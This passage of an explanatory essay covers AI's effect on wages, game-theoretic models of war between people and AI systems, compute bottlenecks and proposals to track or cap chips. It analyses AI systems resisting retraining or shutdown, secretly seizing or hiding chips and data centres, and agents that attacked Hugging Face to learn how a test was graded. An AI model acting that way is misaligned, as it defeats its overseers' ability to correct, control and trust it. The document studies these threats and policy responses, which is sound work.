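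He also finds that scarce compute makes the transition gentler. If a shortage of chips limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually as more chips arrive. Total wages rise throughout, though pay in a particular occupation can fall for a time. If chips are plentiful and software limits automation instead, AI takes over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and the people who did it can suddenly lose much of their income.

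Smith's critics objected that compute would become too cheap to protect anyone's job. Smith replied that the opportunity cost of using AI would rise without limit, because a richer society would have ever more valuable uses for it. In Restrepo's basic model, however, when compute is the limiting factor, the value of each unit falls as compute accumulates, then settles at a constant level. It would rise again only if technology improved, which Restrepo expects if AI also does scientific research. Wages would then rise too, though workers' share of income would still shrink.

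### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. They assume that machines can do tasks up to a certain level of compute, and that this level grows exponentially, in line with trends such as Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. Wages then depend on how many difficult tasks there are.

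| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines soon take over many tasks, but some very hard ones remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

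Output grows by about 2 per cent a year in the business-as-usual scenario and eventually by 18 per cent a year in both AGI scenarios. In the AGI scenarios, wages fall until hiring a person is worth no more than adding another unit of capital, and they stay at that level while output keeps growing. With the model's starting values, that level is a little over 60 per cent below the initial wage.

Total wages don't fall this way in Restrepo's model because he assumes that workers need no scarce inputs other than compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, people also use machines and buildings. AI makes these more profitable in other uses, and the return on capital roughly triples. Workers who moved to a zone without AI would have to pay more to use machines and buildings, so they might not earn their old wages.

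The main model assumes that any capital, even a tractor, can be turned into chips. Korinek and Suh so also consider what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but there are hardly any chips to run it. The few chips earn as much as the workers they could replace, and investors put all their money into making more. Wages fall until AI has taken over all of those tasks. They then rise again, provided that other tasks still need people, while the return on chips falls to that of ordinary capital. Scarce chips therefore protect wages only until enough have been made, which Korinek and Suh think could take a long time.

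### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade, but it puts no lower limit on wages. If Alice's clients paid her only $400 an hour, she would pay Betty at most $200 for the tax return. If they paid her $4 an hour, she would pay Betty at most $2, and Betty might not be able to live on such fees.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that the chance of human wages falling this low is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He reasons that the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the supply of other things workers need. When many workers share one field or factory, each extra worker adds little output, and in a competitive market wages match what the last worker adds.

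He starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. Suppose labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. If AI makes the supply of labour a thousand times larger and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. Technology would have to become twice as productive to make up for that.

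Barnett thinks that better technology could more than offset the downward pressure on wages for many years, even after companies had deployed AGI widely. He is pessimistic about the long run because of physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which he regards as impossible. Once progress slows, he expects scarce land and energy to push wages down.

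Korinek and Suh reach a similar result without assuming AGI. They modify the business-as-usual scenario by adding a fixed input, such as minerals, with a 10 per cent share of output. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour has lost its scarcity value, even though some tasks still need people.

Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor under wages, because when pay was too low to live on, the population shrank and labour became scarcer. AI removes that floor, since an AI worker needs only electricity and a chip. If the rent for a chip fell to the roughly 10 cents an hour it costs to power one, a human bookkeeper could earn at most about 3 cents an hour.

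AI might also make food and housing more expensive, because data centres need land and energy. Smith compares people with the horses that cars replaced. Horses were still good at pulling things, but their owners had more profitable uses for the city land under the stables. People have also lost out to more profitable uses of land. For example, growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

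Smith still thinks this outcome is unlikely for people. Chips require much more than energy, and the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so cheap power alone wouldn't produce unlimited compute. He also expects governments to step in before AI companies price people out of food and electricity. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he described it as a case for some limit on data centres. Factory costs would probably slow the change but not prevent it, so his long-run optimism depends mostly on governments stepping in.

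People may also refuse to let AI do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call the work of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even if AI could do everything. The wage ceiling doesn't apply where customers or voters insist on a human being. Nobody knows how much people would pay for a human to do these jobs once AI did them better and almost for free.

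### Owning chips instead of working

Low wages need not mean poverty, because people can also live on investments, pensions and public support. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because income from investments would rise. The essay appears on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work and so has an interest in promoting this hopeful view.

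In the bookkeeping example, owning a chip pays much better than working. A chip rented out nonstop at $3 an hour brings in about $26,000 a year before costs, while a bookkeeper earning the ceiling wage makes $2,000. The chip's income is about thirteen times the bookkeeper's at any rent, because the chip works three times as fast and more than four times as long.

There were too few chips at the end of 2025 for everyone to live on rent from them. With 16 million running, there was about one for every 500 people. If each chip had rented for $3 an hour and the income had been divided equally, each person would have received about $50 a year, before paying for electricity and replacements. Many more chips would raise this sum unless rents fell in proportion. Ownership is also concentrated in a few large companies, although many people own shares in them through pension funds.

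Smith's argument assumes that people own the AI and so receive its profits even when their wages fall. He worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own the equipment they run on. People would then lose the income from chips and depend on what AI systems were willing to pay them for work.

### What AI systems would gain from trade

An AI system that owned chips could at first have reason to trade with people for land, power stations and other property that it valued more than they did. After it had bought these, people could offer it mainly their labour. Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems could go on buying human labour almost indefinitely and would therefore have a lasting reason to keep the peace. Their proposal includes giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts.

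Restrepo's formula shows how strong that reason might be. It compares H, the value of human labour to an AI system, with Q, the value of the system's own chips, both measured in compute. If one chip-hour could do three hours of any kind of work, replacing the world's 3.5 billion workers would take about 270 million chips. That is about seventeen times as many as were running at the end of 2025, so an AI system that owned every chip running then would gain a great deal by hiring people.

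If the AI system had 2.7 billion chips, human labour would add at most a tenth to what it already had, and if it had 27 billion, at most a hundredth. Its gain would be smaller still because it would have to pay the workers. At some point, the land and energy people use could become worth more to it than their work. Trade can continue under these conditions, but it gives the AI system less and less reason to avoid a conflict it expects to win.

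## Whether people and AI systems could come to violent conflict over computing power

Trade gives an AI system a reason to keep the peace only while it expects to gain more from trading than from fighting. Goldstein thinks there is a serious chance of war between people and AI systems, even though both would do better at peace. He uses "war" to mean any large, sustained, violent conflict fought for a purpose. It could be a war between states, a civil war, or a guerrilla campaign by AI systems that barely coordinate.

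### Which AI systems could fight a war?

Goldstein's argument applies to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly as much power as people. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. A system without this ability wouldn't foresee that its owner might switch it off, so the owner could easily do so.

One objection is that AI systems have no government, and so couldn't organise a war. Goldstein replies that they might build one gradually. They could start by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money for research, pay for a shared police force, and finally collect taxes. He also points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that rebels can fight without a state.

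AI systems need chips to run on, much as rebels need somewhere to live, and whoever controls the chips can switch the systems off. To fight for long, AI systems would need chips that their opponents couldn't easily find or unplug. They might rent these under false names, steal them, or run them in a country that protected them.

Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about land and physical resources, and that a war with people could be over information or control of parts of the internet. Chips would probably still matter in such a war, because even a system that cared only about information would have to store and process it on machines, which need buildings and electricity.

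### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides may fail to reach a deal if both are too confident of winning a war. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between people and AI systems, because nobody knows how to measure an AI system's military strength. There are no past wars between them to learn from, and no one can convert an AI system's test score of 90 per cent into a chance of victory. Biological weapons wouldn't harm an AI system. Researchers can't reliably work out a system's plans by examining its parameters, and it may behave differently in a new situation.

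If people and an AI system were equally unsure who would win a conflict, they could still agree on the odds. But the AI system may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people may not believe that software could be a serious opponent. If people feel certain of victory, they will demand nearly all the chips, and even an AI system that thinks it would probably lose may refuse.

Counting chips could reduce the disagreement. Few factories make them and large data centres are hard to hide, which makes chips easier to count. Someone who knew how many chips the AI systems controlled could estimate how many copies they could run, but estimating what those copies could do would be much harder. Software also improves so fast that a year-old chip count is a poor guide to the systems' current strength.

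A chip's owner may also not be the one controlling it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from someone else's cloud workspace. An AI system that had secretly taken over a data centre would have a reason to hide this, because the owner could cut the power. People might then continue to underestimate the system.

### A shift in power

A deal can also fail because one side expects to become much stronger. Developers have made AI systems steadily more capable by training them with more data and compute, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems may also speed up the development of their successors. Goldstein compares this with earlier shifts in power between states. Some historians argue that Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from using it to develop nuclear weapons.

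A simple calculation shows why a shift in power can make war rational. Suppose people and AI systems share compute worth 1 each year, indefinitely. People would win a war today with probability 0.6, but a war next year or later with probability only 0.2. The winner gets all the compute from then on, and each side loses 0.1 a year to the war. Both sides value each year's compute at 0.9 times the previous year's, so receiving 1 a year indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

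If people fight now, they can expect:

(0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5.0

If they wait, the most the AI systems can give them this year is everything, worth 1. From next year the AI systems could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year by fighting, so they would never leave people more than 0.3. The best peace that people can count on is therefore worth:

1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

People do better by attacking, even though both sides would prefer a deal that permanently gave people 0.6 a year. The deal would be worth 6.0 to people and 4.0 to the AI systems, compared with the 5.0 and 3.0 they could expect from a war now. But people know that the AI systems would have a reason to break the deal next year. AI systems that expect an attack may also strike first.

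The result depends on how suddenly people's chance of winning falls. In the table, that chance falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in equal yearly steps, and the AI systems give up all the compute until the shift is complete.

| Length of the shift | Best peace people can count on | War now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 years | 5.4 | 5.0 |

If the shift is spread over four years, people can do better by keeping the peace. Postponing a sudden shift wouldn't have this effect. If people's chance of winning stayed at 0.6 for three more years and then dropped to 0.2 all at once, they would have the same reason to attack just before the drop. This agrees with Fearon's later work, which Goldstein cites for the view that sudden shifts are the most dangerous.

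Some deals between people and AI systems would change the balance of power between them. Goldstein's examples are deals that let an AI system improve itself and deals that give people control of an off-switch. A system that accepts the off-switch becomes weaker, and people who allow self-improvement face a stronger opponent later. A deal over chips would also change the balance of power.

### Could a shortage of chips slow the shift?

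Factories take years to add large numbers of chips, so a sudden shift in power would have to come mainly from better algorithms. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and find a way to run twice as many copies on the same chips. The extra copies could then look for further improvements. How long this could continue without more chips depends on how much compute it takes to test new ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat AI research as a combination of two inputs, thinking by people or AI systems and compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking harder, for example about which experiments to run. If it is below one, the lack of compute eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers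 there are.

The table shows what happens under the formula if the amount of thinking grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same, assuming both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330 times as much |
| 0.5 | About twice as much |
| 0 | Unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher, and the four companies did. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the process.

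But larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the best models instead of raw compute, they found that each experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a missing experiment.

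The data are too poor to decide between the two, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

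Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback is today. Improving algorithms by 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points to an AI system's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 0.065 points must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the feedback is about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be. The estimate relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

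Even then, AI systems might improve quickly at designing algorithms but slowly at other work. They would need many other abilities to win a war, such as running power stations and keeping supplies moving. Research tasks that only people can do might also slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit but leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a chip shortage would stop the acceleration.

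If the need to run experiments limits AI progress, AI systems will grow stronger roughly as fast as factories deliver chips, and people will be able to see it happening. That makes a peaceful settlement more likely. But each chip would also matter more for future power, so people and AI systems would find it harder to compromise over chips. If the need to run experiments doesn't limit progress, a system could become much stronger on chips that people had already allowed it to use.

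### Keeping a war limited

Two sides already at war may both want to limit the fighting. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

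Armies often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to recognise. Examples include a coastline, a border, and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many such limits work because both sides have something similar to lose. For example, a government may spare its enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so Goldstein fears that a war with them would be hard to limit.

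A large data centre may be the closest thing an AI system has to a city. Goldstein mentions a published "price list" that would match each human city with a cluster of chips, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed price lists in 1955. The threat to destroy a cluster would be stronger if chips were scarcer, because the AI system would lose more.

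The exchange would still be unequal, because a system with copies elsewhere might lose only some of its computing power, while people would lose their homes and their lives. People who bombed data centres would also be destroying things they needed themselves, since some data centres are inside cities and many serve hospitals and banks as well as AI.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein think that present law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a company could replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent, it would have a strong reason to do so. The old system would have a reason to resist, because it couldn't achieve its goals once it was gone. If it did resist, the police and government would take the company's side.

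One model of conflict between people and AI systems is a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include switching off an AI system or retraining it, both of which software companies do routinely.

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems leave people alone | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

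Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of nothing) or keeps the peace (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, which Salib and Goldstein chose as an illustration. If a surprise attack yielded a payoff of only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

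Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off. A law against deleting them might help a little. In one version of the game, people obey such a law but still make the AI systems work for them, which gives people a payoff of 3,500 and the AI systems 1,500. The AI systems prefer this to rebelling, which would bring them 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI systems would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI systems alone.

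### Contracts paid in computing power

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. The AI systems need property rights because otherwise people could confiscate what they earn. They need the right to sue because someone who can destroy an AI system without penalty can threaten it instead of paying it.

A contract in which people and AI systems promised never to attack each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a war. Salib and Goldstein rely on small, ordinary contracts instead. For example, people could pay an AI system to design a vaccine by giving it compute to use for its own goals. At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, lending it 1,000 chips for a year would cost a drug company about $26 million, which might be a good price for a new vaccine.

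In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken in a surprise attack. This assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if both sides value each year's gains at 0.9 of the previous year's and trade once a year, all their future trades are worth only 30 to each side. They would need at least 167 trades a year to prefer trade to an attack.

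Even then, each side would have to trust the other, though larger gains from trade reduce the trust needed. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade, so war is still possible. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 per cent chance is enough.

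Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these studies involved a group that was about to become many times stronger than the other.

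### Would trade keep the peace?

A much stronger AI system might not need to trade with people. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could be true of systems that could reliably overpower people without risk, but they expect comparative advantage to keep even very capable systems trading for a long time. They compare people to the small fish that clean the teeth of larger ones. The small fish are safe only while the larger fish gain more from being cleaned than from eating them, and human labour matters less to an AI system as it gets more chips.

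Trade may also leave people much worse off than they are today, because each side in a bargain compares the offer with what it could get by fighting, not with what it has now. In the power-shift example, people could eventually get only 0.1 a year from a war, so they would accept an offer of 0.11. If they now control all the compute, they would lose 89 per cent of it without a war.

Contract and property rights might even help an AI system gain that much power. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of the world's compute and invest everything they earn in more chips. If their stock triples each year while the world's total doubles, they will own more than half of the total within ten years, and they need not break any law to do so.

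Salib and Goldstein reply that rights also make punishment possible. An AI system that owns property can lose it, so fines and other penalties could deter it as they deter a company. They also argue that contracts avoid the problem of shifting power, because both sides gain from each trade. But trade can make both sides richer and still shift power toward one of them. If people expect to be at an AI system's mercy in ten years, they have a reason to cancel its rights while they still can, and the system has a reason to prepare for that.

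Giving an AI system its own chips as payment strengthens it permanently, whereas people who only let it use their chips for a certain number of hours can stop when the contract ends. But such a contract leaves the AI system dependent on people's willingness to renew it, and the system may not consider itself safe enough to give up the option of attacking.

### Why destroying people would end the supply of chips

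Making chips still takes many people, in the fabs and at the companies that supply them. An AI system trying to get as much compute as possible would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, even if it didn't care about them.

Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents. In peace the stock grows by 50 per cent a year and an AI system gets a tenth of it. If the system goes to war and wins, it gets all 50 million, but production stops and a fifth of the chips fail each year.

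| Years from now | A tenth of the stock in peace | The whole stock after a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | 50 million |
| 2 | 11 million | 32 million |
| 4 | 25 million | 20 million |
| 6 | 57 million | 13 million |

After four years, the AI system would have more chips if it stayed at peace than if it attacked and won. By the end of the eighth year, it would also have done more total computing. A system with a goal to finish within two years would still do better to attack.

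The calculation also assumes that the AI system couldn't restart chip production by itself. If robots could build and run a new chip industry before the captured chips wore out, the system would lose much less by destroying people. But new fabs take years to open even with the existing industry supplying them. Robots would also have to replace that industry, including the mines, chemical plants and toolmakers, which is probably far harder than automating a single fab.

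People's bargaining power may last until late in the automation of chip production and then collapse. If production has a hundred essential steps and robots can do 99 of them, people can still stop it by refusing to do the last one. Once robots can do that step too, refusing no longer stops production. A sudden shift like this makes war more likely, because people who see it coming have a reason to act first.

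Long before then, the AI system may need only a few hundred thousand engineers and technicians to keep the fabs supplied, and it would then have no reason to protect the other 8 billion people. It might force these workers to do their jobs by threatening them, as occupying armies have done with factory workers. If it paid them well instead, it could still take away their right to vote or to choose another job. They would be safer if they could organise a strike, but they work for different companies in different countries, and some might accept an offer that others refused.

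### Parties that can't bargain

All these arguments treat an AI system as a party that can make and keep a deal. Some people disagree and think a dangerous AI system would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival state. A system might pursue its goal without considering offers, or be so strong that it had no reason to accept them. Goldstein excludes very strong systems from his argument for this reason. He also assumes that both sides act rationally.

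An AI system that understands offers may still be unable to make a binding promise. It may exist as thousands of copies with different tasks and information, and an agreement with one copy might not bind the rest. Its developer might also replace it with a new version that has different goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals could act as a single party if they could coordinate. People have the same difficulty, because no government could promise that every other government and company would respect an AI system's rights.

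A group needs less organisation to fight than to keep an agreement. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody could have signed an agreement on behalf of them all. Offering them chips probably wouldn't have stopped them, because they were mainly trying to find out how a test was graded. Telling them the truth about the grader might have been enough to stop them, if they had believed it. Otherwise, OpenAI and Hugging Face could only have kept the agents out or shut them down.

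## Proposals to limit or share computing power

Bargaining between people and AI systems may fail, or one side may be unable to bargain at all. Some researchers therefore propose limiting how much computing power anyone can gather. Others ask how people and AI systems should divide computing power if AI systems ever have a fair claim to some of it.

### Why regulators look to chips

A government that wants to control AI could try to regulate data, algorithms, trained models or chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are the easiest of these to control. An inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Data centres with thousands of AI chips use so much power that they are hard to hide. Unlike a trained model, a chip can't be copied by whoever has it. Since TSMC makes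 nearly all of the most capable chips, regulating that one company would affect most of the supply.

Limits on computing power could cover data-centre AI chips without affecting ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Some dangerous work needs too little compute for limits on large clusters to stop it. Such limits would not have prevented the training of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That training took fewer than 10²³ operations, while GPT-4's took about 2 × 10²⁵, at least 200 times as many. The limits also would not have stopped the researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's public models with a single GPU and $200.

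### A quota or a reserve

The simplest way to keep compute scarce would be to cap the number of AI chips that factories may make each year. Sastry and colleagues list several drawbacks of such a quota. Chips would become more expensive, which would hurt buyers who can barely afford them now. Chipmakers would have less reason to build factories, so production couldn't rise quickly if governments changed their minds. Officials would also have no say in who got the chips.

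A compute reserve would avoid some of these problems. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips, then decide when to sell them or rent them out. They would pay market prices, so chipmakers would keep building fabs. Every six months, for example, the reserve's managers could review whether society was keeping up with AI progress. If it wasn't, they might fill only half of each order and hold the rest for at least another six months. Meanwhile, they could rent out the stored chips for graphics or low-risk AI projects.

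Holding half of all new chips for six months delays the average chip by only three months. If a reserve had done this throughout 2026, buyers would have had about 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year instead of the projected 53 million. To slow AI by years, the reserve would have to keep more chips for longer, and those chips would lose value as faster ones arrived. Even holding half of Nvidia's output alone for six months would tie up about $100 billion, because the company takes in roughly $100 billion a quarter.

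Sastry and colleagues list these drawbacks of the reserve, along with the higher prices that such a large buyer would probably cause. They also warn that the reserve could give too much power to the people who run it, since societies rarely let officials set the pace of a whole technical field.

The stored chips would themselves be a danger. In the 2026 example, the reserve would end the year with about 10 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as China had at the start. If a government released them all to its own military, or an AI system took control of them, the reserve might cause the kind of sudden shift in power it was meant to prevent.

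### Tracking chips

Officials can't enforce a limit unless they know where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to fake or remove, and engineers still have to work out how to add one cheaply. Inspectors would have to check that chip factories registered everything they made, perhaps by putting sensors on the machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. They would also have to visit buyers periodically, because a record of a sale doesn't prove that the buyer still has the chip.

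A registry shows who owns a chip but not what it is computing. To find that out, regulators could make cloud companies check their customers' identities and report very large jobs. Chips might also keep an encrypted log, so a developer could prove how much compute a training run used without revealing the training data. Most of this technology is at an early stage, and the information it gathered would attract spies.

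The United States moved closer to compulsory chip tracking in 2026, mainly to stop smuggling to China. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. Accounts differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from another House committee, says the bill requires location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지'의무화* (2026) says the approved version didn't force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch.

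The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by November. In early December the last lawmaker who had to approve including it in the final bill did so, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

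Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits.

In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in other countries. All these measures concern where American chips go and who uses them abroad. None limits how many chips a company in the United States may buy, though a reserve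 or a cap would need much of the same information.

### A cap on training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, want much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the MIRI draft borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

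MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

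GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as many operations to train as the ban would allow, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. People could still use existing AI models, and researchers could keep developing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 chip working at 30 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sixteen of them, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take 24 days to perform 10²² operations and almost seven years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore do little that the treaty forbids.

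The draft treaty would keep the ability to build stronger AI scarce by capping the size of training runs, but it would not cap the number of chips. Fabs could keep working under inspection, though any that refused would have to close. If most stayed open, the ban on large training runs would leave more chips for running existing models, and compute might become cheaper.

A fixed cap would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, then in less than three years a developer could train a model as good as GPT-4 without exceeding the cap. The draft therefore lets a technical body lower the thresholds. It also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips, though such research is much harder to police than a data centre.

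Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would delay useful AI, cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think racing to superintelligence is worse, but accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as direct communication channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs.

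### Do limits make conflict less likely?

The best argument for limits comes from the bargaining model of war, in which the side losing power has less reason to attack if the shift is slow than if it is sudden. A cap on training would slow the growth of AI systems' abilities, and fewer chips would reduce the number of copies of those systems that could run. Governments would also have more time to check each other's claims.

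Tracking chips could help even without a cap, because rivals that agree on how many each side has are less likely to disagree about who would win. During the Cold War, American politicians pushed for more missiles because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Sastry and colleagues expect openness about compute to prevent similar mistakes, but note that it could sometimes make a race worse.

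But a limit also makes cheating more valuable. At the end of 2025, 10,000 H100s made up 0.05 per cent of the world's AI compute and gave their owner no lead over anyone. If everyone else obeyed the MIRI treaty, the same chips could train a model in 100 days, using 26 times the permitted number of operations. They would cost $340 million at the H100's release price. Smugglers already work on roughly this scale. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that have each handled transactions worth more than $100 million.

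Anyone who cheated would have to stay hidden for those 100 days. The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts. Scher and colleagues propose that investigators monitor power consumption, trace sales, interview whistleblowers and inspect sites at short notice. A government could put the data centre underground, but then more people would know about it.

The consequences of a discovery are less clear. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the facility. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, except that the attacker would have to publicly explain the attack and submit to a review. The reviewing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously, so apparently either of them could block a finding against itself, while smaller countries could not.

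Limits on computing power concentrate control even when everyone complies. The managers of a reserve could refuse chips to a critic of the government, and a well-connected company could persuade them to refuse its competitors. If chips had remote off-switches, a hacker who learned to use them could shut down data centres anywhere. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small users, reviewing the rules regularly and giving those affected legal protections, but such safeguards work only where courts are independent. Countries cut off from chips would also try harder to build their own supply chains, and limits might eventually have no effect on them.

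The case for tracking is the strongest because it gives governments better information without giving anyone control of the supply. A cap on training makes sense mainly for those who think a sudden and dangerous jump in AI abilities is likely, because only a danger of that size would justify the policing a cap needs. A reserve carries much of the same political risk and would gain less time than a cap unless it grew enormous.

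### Claimants that can copy themselves

These limits treat AI systems as things for people to control. If some AI systems had interests of their own, people might owe them a share of the world's resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers this possibility for income and resources in general, but its argument also applies to compute.

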